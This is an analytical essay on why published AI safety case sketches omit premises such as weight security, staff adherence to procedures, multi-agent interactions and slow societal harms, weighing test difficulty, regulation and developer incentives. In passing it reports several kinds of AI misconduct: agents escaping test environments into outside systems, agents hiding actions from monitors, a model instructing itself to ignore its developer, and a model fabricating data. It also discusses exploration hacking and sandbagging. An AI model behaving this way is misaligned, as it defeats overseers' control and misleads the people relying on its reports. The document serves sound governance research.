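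The opposing view is that these harms call for monitoring and public policy, because no developer can supply the evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control with no single agent or defining event behind it, which society would largely have to manage by overseeing how AI spreads and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as taxes on AI revenue and international agreements, would also require government action.

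*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces risk from inside an AI system to its immediate surroundings, then through society to the eventual harm. A developer can test the early part of this path, though the inside of a model is hard to interpret. It has little evidence about the later part, where some risks fade and others accumulate or concentrate. A developer required to prove that its model will not weaken democracy would have to give up or write something that no reviewer could check.

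That objection is right about the evidence, but it doesn't justify a broad conclusion. A developer that can argue only about catastrophic misuse should claim only that that risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers establish which part of the range of risks a case covers and how it fits with other cases. If the developer has evidence, such as persuasion tests or usage figures, it can publish this for whoever is responsible for the total.

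Slow harms are also hard to leave to others, because they can change the numbers in a safety case about catastrophes. The misuse sketch leaves out any argument that a model is safe on balance, even if people misuse it, because AI makes society more resilient. Clymer and colleagues explain that their formula could include this, since greater resilience would reduce D, the average damage from a successful attempt, or make success less likely. Their example is AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the earlier invented example, where the assistant added $30 million of risk a year, halving D would cut that to $15 million.

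Slow harms can raise D. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how small disruptions might weaken a society until one critical event becomes a catastrophe. Suppose that hospitals have lost experienced staff and fewer people trust official health advice, so a successful biological attack does twice as much damage. The assistant's contribution then rises from $30 million to $60 million, even though the model, its safeguards and the attackers have not changed. A developer that treats D as fixed therefore assumes that society will stay as resilient as it was when the experts made their estimate.

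## Are the premises left out because they are hard to test?

People who write safety cases may argue for what they can test and leave out the rest. If so, premises that are harder to support with evidence would be missing more often. Premises about slow harms to society would be missing most often, and premises about the security of the model weights much less often, since companies in many industries already pay experts to test their security.

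### Rating the premises

Difficulty has at least four parts that one can check separately:

- whether specialists accept a test for the premise, as when auditors check a carmaker's safety work against ISO 26262, a standard that Barrett and colleagues cite
- whether past cases give a failure rate
- whether the system has a clear boundary, so that the author knows where to look for problems
- whether the author can get the evidence

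The table rates how hard it is for a developer writing about its own model to test each of the five premises. "Yes" scores 0, "partly" 1 and "no" 2, so a higher total means the premise is harder to test.

| Premise | Accepted test | Known failure rate | Clear boundary | Developer can get the evidence | Difficulty (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay secure | Yes: audits and penetration tests | No: a few leaks | Yes: every place that holds a copy | Yes: its own access records | 2 |
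| Developer follows its procedures | Yes: process audits | Partly: many alerts, few real emergencies | Partly: partners and contractors also run the model | Yes: its own logs and staff | 2 |
| Misuse and later changes stay within limits | Partly: red teams and capability tests | Partly: many jailbreaks, few large-scale attacks | Partly: clear only while the developer hosts the model | Partly: its own users, but not people with copies | 4 |
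| Interacting systems stay safe | No: early experiments only | No | Partly: clear inside one company | Partly: its own agents only | 6 |
| Slow harms to society | No: tests of single effects, such as persuasion | No | No | No: the total depends on other companies | 8 |

These ratings are judgements, and some could be a point higher. Barrett and colleagues note that safety-critical industries require people in safety roles to prove their competence, while AI safety testing has no comparable framework. An auditor would therefore have less to check an AI company's staff against.

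The next table compares how hard each premise is to test with the earlier count of how six published sketches treat it. "Not argued" means that a sketch assumes the premise, excludes it or never mentions it. Misuse and later changes together have 12 entries because the earlier count treated them as separate premises.

| Premise | Difficulty | Not argued | Excluded or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay secure | 2 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
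| Developer follows its procedures | 2 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Misuse and later changes stay within limits | 4 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Interacting systems stay safe | 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Slow harms to society | 8 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The bottom two rows fit well with the explanation that premises are left out because they are hard to test. There is no accepted test for how thousands of agents will behave together or for what AI will do to public trust over ten years, and no sketch includes an argument about either.

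Difficulty of testing explains the top two rows badly. Weight security and adherence to procedures are the easiest premises to test on this scale, yet only one sketch includes an argument for either, and that argument is weak. Misuse and later changes are harder to test, but the sketches include arguments for them in 5 of 12 cases. Marking weight security "partly" on its test and its boundary would raise its score to 4, the same as misuse, but difficulty would still not explain why misuse gets five arguments and weight security gets none.

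The last column follows difficulty much more closely. Writers at least rely on the easy premises, and they exclude or ignore the hard ones. Difficulty may therefore affect whether a premise appears in a sketch at all. A simpler explanation would be that writers cover the premises their argument obviously needs. They can hardly argue that monitoring will stop a model without bringing up whether the monitoring will stay in place, but they can finish the same argument without mentioning society. Five premises and six closely related sketches are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

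### What the writers say about feasibility

Several writers say that difficulty limited what they covered. Goemans and colleagues write that a safety case covering all potential risks across a system's life cycle "does not seem feasible today". They chose cyberattacks partly because researchers already understood the routes to harm fairly well, and they chose an inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood kind.

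But their remark concerns a complete case, which can be unachievable because of its hardest parts even if the others are routine. Goemans and colleagues suggest routine governance audits as evidence of thorough testing, including audits against ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. They don't suggest the same audits for the developer's monitoring or emergency shutdown.

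AISI wrote sketches because of open research problems, and it named two other obstacles to full cases for much more advanced models. Such cases would need many types of evidence, and researchers disagree widely, for example about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures. None of these obstacles concerns theft or whether a company keeps its promises.

Feakins and colleagues are more confident that established safety practice can carry over to frontier AI. Their own argument runs from a top-level goal down to evidence from published research on frontier AI safety. They show that someone can draw up such a structure now, but not that the methods would work on a particular model, which is harder to show.

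Balesni and colleagues give the longest list of unsolved problems, mostly about the parts of the safety case that they argue at length. They say there is no agreed way to check that a list of dangerous capabilities is complete. Stopping a model from deliberately underperforming in tests is also an open problem, they say. They know of no reliable way to show that a red team is better at defeating safeguards than the AI system it imitates, and they are unsure how to give the red team the right incentives. Weight security already had a detailed literature, and they cover it in two short paragraphs that refer readers to RAND's report instead of arguing for the premise.

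### Hard claims that writers argue anyway

The debate sketch has the clearest example. Debate training can only reward arguments that the model tries. A model might avoid some strategies so that training never reinforces them, for instance by withholding a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, Buhl and colleagues need an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried.

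They say they do not know how to get one, but they offer six early ideas, such as training a second model to predict how much the first would gain from exploring further, or sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate what the debaters could have found. They strongly expect to need new methods for looking inside models. They also say their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main danger at this step is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the box for that evidence blank.

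Even so, the guarantee has its own place in the diagram, with claims above it and possible objections beside it. But Buhl and colleagues give only one sentence to whether staff will follow the deployment protocol. The five areas for further research they list at the end include neither datacentre security nor adherence to the protocol. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", so they were willing to publish an argument with large gaps.

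A safety case sketch can include premises that are hard to test because its evidence does not have to be real. Grosse tells readers of his interpretability sketch to assume that all the evidence is hypothetical and reflects an optimistic view of how the experiments will turn out. He could have added an equally hypothetical penetration test in a sentence or two. Staff at Apollo Research had no access to an AI company's security records, but they could have made them up, as they did the test results for their imaginary agent.

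The numbers that Balesni and colleagues invent for their agent show how easily a premise about people can enter a calculation. In their example, automated monitoring misses 1% of attempts to poison training data. Human reviewers then fail to recognise 0.5% of the attempts that the monitoring has flagged. The share that gets past both is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495, or about 1.5%.

Half of those attempts fail because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves a risk of about 0.75% per attempt. Part of the automated monitoring relies on classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and Balesni and colleagues note that nobody has yet validated these classifiers in the way their example requires.

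The reviewers' 0.5% miss rate depends on how well a company's staff do their job. Balesni and colleagues warn that reviewers can become less vigilant during long quiet periods, and they recommend simulated attacks to keep reviewers alert and reveal any decline. If reviewers came to miss 5% of flagged attempts, the same calculation would give a risk of about 3%, four times as high. Balesni and colleagues had the formula and a way to test for the decline, but in their outline they simply state that human review will stay effective.

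Access to evidence matters much more for a real case than for a sketch. No outside author could have gathered the information behind Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, the subject of *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, without the company's help. Companies can give outsiders such help. For example, METR (2026) received non-public evidence from Anthropic for its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its pilot with four developers, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. An outside author may therefore lack evidence because the company has not given permission, even when the evidence is easy to collect.

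### Whether audits give usable numbers

Someone who thinks the premises are left out because they are hard to test could reply that weight security only looks easy to test. An audit shows whether a company complies with a standard, but not how likely the company is to stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing the weights.

This reply has good support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes new hardware for holding weights, partly because people might be able to reason more rigorously about its security than about that of the protected areas inside today's processors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI datacentres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. It also found no confirmed, publicly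 documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or two leaks, but neither finding shows how often security against theft by states fails.

If the attacker is a state, the difficulty rating for weight security rises from 2 to 6, the same as for interactions among AI systems. There is no accepted test and no failure rate. The boundary is only partial because the attacker may go through suppliers, and access to evidence is only partial because governments keep their abilities secret. For state attackers, difficulty is a plausible reason for the missing argument.

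The difficulty posed by state attackers is a poor reason for leaving out all other attackers. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic lists controls it uses against non-state thieves, including two-person authorisation, control over the software on employees' computers, and limits on how fast data can leave its network. Anthropic describes the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. A developer could make that narrower claim in a safety case and say openly that it does not cover states.

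Some of these controls can also be quantified. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and data can leave the network at no more than 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take about 11.6 days. If staff reliably noticed and stopped an unusual transfer within a day, a thief would get less than 9% of the weights. The developer would still need evidence that nobody could switch off the limit or walk out with a disk, but a reviewer could check the arithmetic without knowing the probability of an attack.

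Writers who demanded precise probabilities would also have to drop many claims about the model itself. Barrett and colleagues say that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this only by observing a system's behaviour from outside. By simple statistics, ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Google DeepMind's safety case rests on far less evidence, and Barrett and colleagues found that nine of its 11 tests of situational awareness checked for essentially the same ability, noticing that a task required a change to a configuration file.

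When writers wanted to make an argument but lacked the numbers, they found other ways to make it. Goemans and colleagues use a threshold that has no number attached. In the misuse sketch, Clymer and colleagues survey experts to estimate some of the quantities they cannot measure, and they consider their evaluation method practical for developers. A developer could use either approach for theft, although experts' estimates of what a state can do would be much less certain than their estimates of what a novice can do.

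The reply is weaker for procedures. Compliance and results can still differ, but the developer can measure both, because staff handle alerts every day and no secretive attacker is involved. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. To check a deadline for answering alerts, for example, a company only has to compare the deadline with the times in its own logs.

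## Are the premises left out because nobody requires them?

The easiest of the five premises to test are that the model's weights are secure and that the developer follows its own procedures, but the sketches hardly argue for either. Perhaps people who write about AI safety cover only what their institution, their commission or the law requires, and nobody required these arguments.

If so, documents with different purposes should cover different premises, even when they come from the same company in the same year. We should also see developers start to cover a premise soon after a rule requires it.

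### The purpose of AISI's sketches

AISI staff co-wrote four of the six sketches, so the institute's aims probably shaped them a great deal. When AISI announced the programme, it planned to focus on loss of control and autonomy in models more advanced than any that existed at the time. It wanted to map uncertainties, open problems and current techniques.

The first collaborations reflected that goal. AISI worked with Apollo Research on evaluations that look inside models, with Redwood Research on control, with the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence, and with another organisation on automated safety research. None of these projects was specifically about weight security or whether companies keep their promises, although the work on types of evidence could have included both. AISI first hired machine-learning researchers and planned to build up its expertise on social and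 organisational questions.

A sketch meant to reveal missing research gains little from arguing for a premise that an ordinary audit could support. That may be why Buhl and colleagues say so much about exploration hacking and so little about the deployment protocol. It would also explain why the premises that are easiest to support get so little argument, which can't be explained by the difficulty of supporting them.

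AISI's purpose doesn't explain well why the sketches leave out interactions between AI systems, though. Many AI systems evading control together would be a loss of control, and hardly anyone knew how to test for it, so the subject suited the programme well. Two of the four sketches are about people misusing models, which is outside the focus AISI had announced, so it could presumably have supported a sketch about theft or lapses in procedure too.

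Developers' own documents fit the explanation better. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both covered weight security in their safety policies, which have a different purpose, but did not argue for it in their sketches. That division is sensible, but someone who reads only the safety case will not find the argument.

### The EU Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission could not enforce this until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can comply. The Code is voluntary, so a developer can show compliance in another way, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

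Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. There they must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This comes close to requiring a safety case with its premises stated. Developers must also judge the overall risk as well as each individual risk, a step that Goemans and colleagues marked as out of scope.

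The Code is most detailed on weight security. The developer must name the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, including senior managers and AI models that try to copy themselves, and outside groups comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. States are not on this minimum list, though the developer must add any other attackers it expects. The developer then explains how its measures stop these attackers. The measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, background checks on staff, and frequent attempts by testers to break in. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

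Developers agree to check at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety framework, and to record any lapses and the reasons for them. Samwald and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Developers also have to update a model's report if further training, new tools or more computing power undermine the original justification. If they make such a change deliberately, they must update the report before releasing the change.

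The Code covers the other two premises less thoroughly. It lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk, which a developer has to consider, but it does not require the developer to test a team of agents. The developer also has to consider risks to society as a whole, such as harm to democratic processes or a concentration of power, and then decide which of them its model poses.

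The Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. But it defines this as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, so a chatbot that shifted opinion without anyone intending it would probably fall outside that definition. The Code also covers only risks that stem from a single model, not the combined risk from many companies' models.

### Whether the EU rules cover internal testing

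Several of the sketches are about AI systems that a company uses internally, so it matters whether the AI Act applies before a model goes on sale. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. A legal memorandum summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that the Act applies once a company releases a system to its own staff. On that reading, the Act covers everyday internal use but not earlier testing.

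This became a practical question when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of a Euronews report, the AI Office judged the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, then asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases.

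*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An escape from a test environment hardly fits that description, even though the agents reached real systems.

In *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Whatever the outcome, signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risks during development as well, but they have to write the full report on a model only when it goes on the market. A developer that kept a model for internal use might never have to write one.

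### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, internal governance to ensure it carries out its processes, and catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The word "modification" extends the requirement to tampering, which RAND's security levels leave out.

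A large developer must also comply with its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Breaking a promise in the framework can therefore violate the law. This gives the company a reason to check whether its staff keep the promises, but it is not evidence that they do.

None of the ten topics is about interactions between AI systems. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes slow harms, because it covers only death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model contributed to two unrelated deaths a month, the total would pass 50 in a little over two years without meeting the definition.

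New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten topics as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way. But a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas in California it describes how it "approaches" them. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will be able to make further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

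### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

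The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives the text of the accord, in which each company promises to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The team and the auditor have to check whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which is very nearly the premise that a developer follows its procedures. None of the four commitments mentions theft of model weights, and cybersecurity appears only as an area in which companies should monitor what their models can do.

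The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are due to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method, so one company's auditor might examine every system while another's examines a single product.

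The White House has also discussed a framework for assessing models' cybersecurity risks before release, but Semafor reports that it does not plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which premises the framework covers.

| Premise | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay secure | Yes: which attackers, and how the measures stop them | Yes: practices against insiders and outsiders | No |
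| Developer follows its procedures | Yes: a yearly check for lapses | Yes: internal governance, and no false statements about compliance | Yes: an internal team, an auditor and a board committee |
| Misuse and later changes stay within limits | Yes: monitoring, and updated reports | Partly: catastrophic misuse, and reports on substantially modified models | Partly: monitoring during deployment |
| Interacting systems stay safe | Partly: a possible source of risk to consider | No | No |
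| Slow harms to society | Partly: manipulation, and other risks the developer identifies | No: single incidents only | No |

The sketches most often exclude or ignore the two premises that the rules cover least. This fits the explanation that premises are left out because nobody requires them, but lawmakers and sketch writers may both have avoided these subjects because there is no accepted test for them.

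### Descriptions and arguments

A developer could meet California's requirement on weight security by accurately describing its encryption, access rules and staff vetting, without claiming that the weights are secure. A safety case would also need to state which attackers these measures stop and how likely others are to get through. New York's wording requires more detail, but neither of those claims.

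The EU Code does call for it, but the public may see little of it. Developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. In California, large developers regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and these summaries are exempt from the public records law. Some of the arguments missing from the sketches may therefore already exist in documents that outsiders cannot read.

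The rules also differ on when a developer must report that a premise has failed. In California and New York, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A developer whose weights were stolen without any known harm might have nothing to report, even though a safety case that relied on secure weights would have failed. Under the EU Code, a developer reports a serious breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved.

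Powers of investigation may matter more than documents for the premise about procedures. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that EU regulators can interview a company's employees, and that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer can tell an investigator that nobody reads the alerts, a fact unlikely to appear in a framework.

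The EU's maximum penalties are also much larger. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for later violations.

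### Before and after the rules

Developers wrote about weight security well before any of these rules applied. METR first compared safety policies in August 2024 and found that all three it studied committed to protecting the weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves. All three also stated an intention to explore accountability, for example through oversight by boards or third parties. By December 2025, more companies had published policies, but the share covering these subjects had hardly changed. Of 12 policies, 11 covered weight security and all 12 covered accountability.

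Company practice seems to have shaped the rules at least as much as the reverse. Before the EU obligations began, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) matched passages from companies' public documents to measures in a draft of the Code. The California and New York texts both acknowledge that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

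Both texts add that not every developer was providing consistent and sufficient information. A law may most affect the companies that previously did least, but METR's comparison cannot show this because it includes only companies with a policy. Twenty companies had agreed to publish one under the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Only 12 policies existed by December 2025, so at least eight of those companies had not published one.

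A better test is whether developers began to cover subjects that the Code added to common practice, such as harmful manipulation. In December 2025, four months after the EU obligations began, METR listed manipulation among the threats in only two of the 12 policies, Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, and failures among interacting AI systems in none. The new requirement had not quickly changed what most developers published, although four months is a short time, the Code is voluntary, and developers could have covered both subjects in confidential reports to the AI Office.

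Risk reports on actual models changed more in 2026, mainly in their coverage of procedures. Earlier policies mostly stated intentions about oversight, whereas Anthropic's August 2026 report assessed the company's monitoring and disclosed gaps in its safeguards. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and Google DeepMind's scheming case had already addressed internal use before California's law took effect.

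The timing fits the explanation, but there were other causes too. Anthropic's own policy calls for risk reports, and the company had just investigated its models' break-ins. OpenAI overhauled its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. California requires only summaries of such assessments, so the law alone would not have produced this much detail. The 2026 sketch about RobotCorp also discusses insiders and growth in an agent's abilities, though it was written for research and not to comply with any of these rules.

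New York's law will allow a narrower comparison from January 2027. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks on the same ten topics. If their explanations of weight security and internal governance then become much fuller, New York's demand for detail would be a plausible cause, unless a major incident or new company policy comes at the same time.

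## Are the premises left out because developers gain from a narrow scope?

A developer that writes a safety case is usually arguing for something it wants to do, such as releasing a model it has spent months training. Each premise it tries to support gives the case another way to fail, so it has an incentive to include fewer. If this incentive explains the omissions, we would expect developers to leave the premises out more often than authors who have no product to release.

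Developers can leave out premises without intending to mislead anyone. In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, because the author wants to show that the system is safe and may not ask impartially whether it is. They expect overconfidence and groupthink to make this worse.

### How a developer could gain

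A narrow claim is easier to get approved. Suppose a reviewer has an 85% chance of accepting the argument for any one premise, independently of the others. If the developer has to argue for five premises, the case passes about 44% of the time. If the developer argues for one and the reviewer lets it assume the other four, the case for the same system passes 85% of the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits, describes pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

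A developer also loses market share when it delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research environments involves "great cost and delays". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

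Several safety frameworks already refer to competitors. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that indicate they consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise.

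An admitted weakness can also be used against a developer in court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawyer who expected such a suit might well advise against publishing a list of premises that the company cannot support, and the list could also help attackers find weaknesses. But leaving the premises out has legal risks too, since California forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with a published framework.

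Finally, much of the evidence about staff and security is confidential, so a developer can withhold it without revealing whether it is good or bad. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. It describes a review by METR and Redwood Research in July and August 2026, which found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what was redacted. Readers could not tell whether any information removed would have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

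Confidentiality matters much less for sketches, because their authors can invent the evidence.

### Developers and outside authors compared

The table takes the 36 judgements from the earlier comparison of six sketches and groups them by author and subject. The two developers are Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI staff co-wrote the other four sketches.

| Authors and subject | Argued | Assumed | Excluded | Absent |
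|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, on misaligned models (2 sketches) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Outside authors, on misaligned models (2 sketches) | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside authors, on misuse (2 sketches) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The developers argue for none of their 12 entries, while the outside authors argue for 6 of 24. This fits the prediction, but five of those six entries come from the sketches about cyberattacks and misuse, whose main subject is one of the premises. On misaligned models, the outside authors argue for only one of 12 entries.

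The outside authors had no release date to meet and no security lapses to hide, yet none of them argues that the weights are secure. They also make no argument about interactions or slow harms to society. A company's wish to release its product cannot directly explain these omissions.

The incentive explanation better accounts for whether a sketch mentions a premise at all. Developers don't mention the premise in half of their entries, compared with one in 12 for outside authors writing about misaligned models. An author with nothing to sell can write "we assume the weights are secure" without consequence, whereas a developer's customers and regulators might ask about it. However, the entries for Google DeepMind come from a review whose purpose was to find gaps, and Grosse was writing only components of a case for Anthropic. Outside authors also fail to mention a premise in 4 of their 12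 entries on misuse.

With only two documents from developers, one different sketch could change the result of this comparison. The four outside sketches are also not independent of one another, and shared funders could reduce their independence in the same way as shared authors. Outside authors were also trying to make a safety argument work, so they may be prone to some of the same motivated reasoning as a company.

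Developers' incentives could also have influenced outside authors indirectly. Buhl, Sett and colleagues limited their 2024 paper on safety cases to dangerous capabilities because developers' safety frameworks had the same limit. If companies kept those frameworks narrow for commercial reasons, authors who adopted the same scope would have repeated the omissions without any commercial motive of their own. Comparing developers with outside authors cannot detect this influence.

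Outside groups also need access to developers' models and staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the teams that assess it and can choose which employees they speak to. One of these teams is from Apollo Research, where most of the scheming sketch's authors worked. Apollo announced the arrangement two years after the sketch, so the arrangement's terms did not cause the sketch's omissions. But a group that hopes to get access may already be careful about what it asks for.

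Outside authors ask for more when they write requirements for developers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for separate arguments about AI systems that misbehave on their own and about rogue insiders, whom most of the sketches neglect. We would expect this if developers' incentives narrow their safety cases, but outside authors may also ask for more because it is easier to require an argument than to supply one.

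### Maynard's study of orphan risks

Companies date their safety frameworks and publish new versions, so the frameworks provide a longer record than the sketches. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, July 2026) compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard defines an orphan risk as one that may matter greatly to society but that companies' safety work is not organised to address.

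The main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI made it one of four risks to track, with its own scale from low to critical. Sixteen months later, the company removed it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracked risks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Maynard points out that these measures had no published thresholds and did not commit the company to any particular response.

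In May 2026, the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in an OpenAI document explaining how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown. But regulators had begun to influence the list of risks. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses for itself and those regulators choose for it.

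Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to remain in the frameworks companies write for themselves: how measurable a risk is, how severe it is, how easy it is to audit, and how much addressing it would hurt the company's competitive position. Only the last is directly about what a company gains. Measurability and auditability fit the explanation that some premises are too hard to test. Filtering by severity could be a sensible way to set priorities or a convenient way to avoid awkward subjects, and the published documents cannot show which motive the companies had.

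Nor does the return of manipulation separate incentive from legal duty, since a new law changes what a company gains by leaving something out.

All four companies have products, so the study has no comparison group of authors without products. Google DeepMind competes in the same market as OpenAI, yet it included manipulation in its framework, so commercial pressure does not always keep the subject out. Maynard also derived the filters from the documents they are meant to explain, and would need other documents to test them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Because these criteria come from outside AI, the companies' own choice of risks has less influence on what counts as a gap.

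The orphan risks study is also connected to one of its subjects, Anthropic. It grew out of a draft by Anthropic's model Fable 5, though Maynard then spent three days rewriting it without the model. Its results apply mainly to slow harms. Nearly all the policies that METR compared cover weight security, so the frameworks do not generally neglect that premise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the fuller frameworks from five leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. These parts would let an outsider show that a company had broken its own rules, so a company has an obvious reason to leave them vague.

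In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), MIRI, a research institute, accuses the companies of systematically communicating in ways that hide the hard problems. It also argues that many gaps in the published strategies reflect real gaps in the companies' plans. If so, a developer might omit a premise because it has no good argument for it, and a reader of the safety case could not distinguish this from concealment.

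### What developers can say in reply

Some developers have published findings that made them look bad. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI made public in September, though no industry-wide rules required it to. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developer. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then invented the earnings data it had failed to find.

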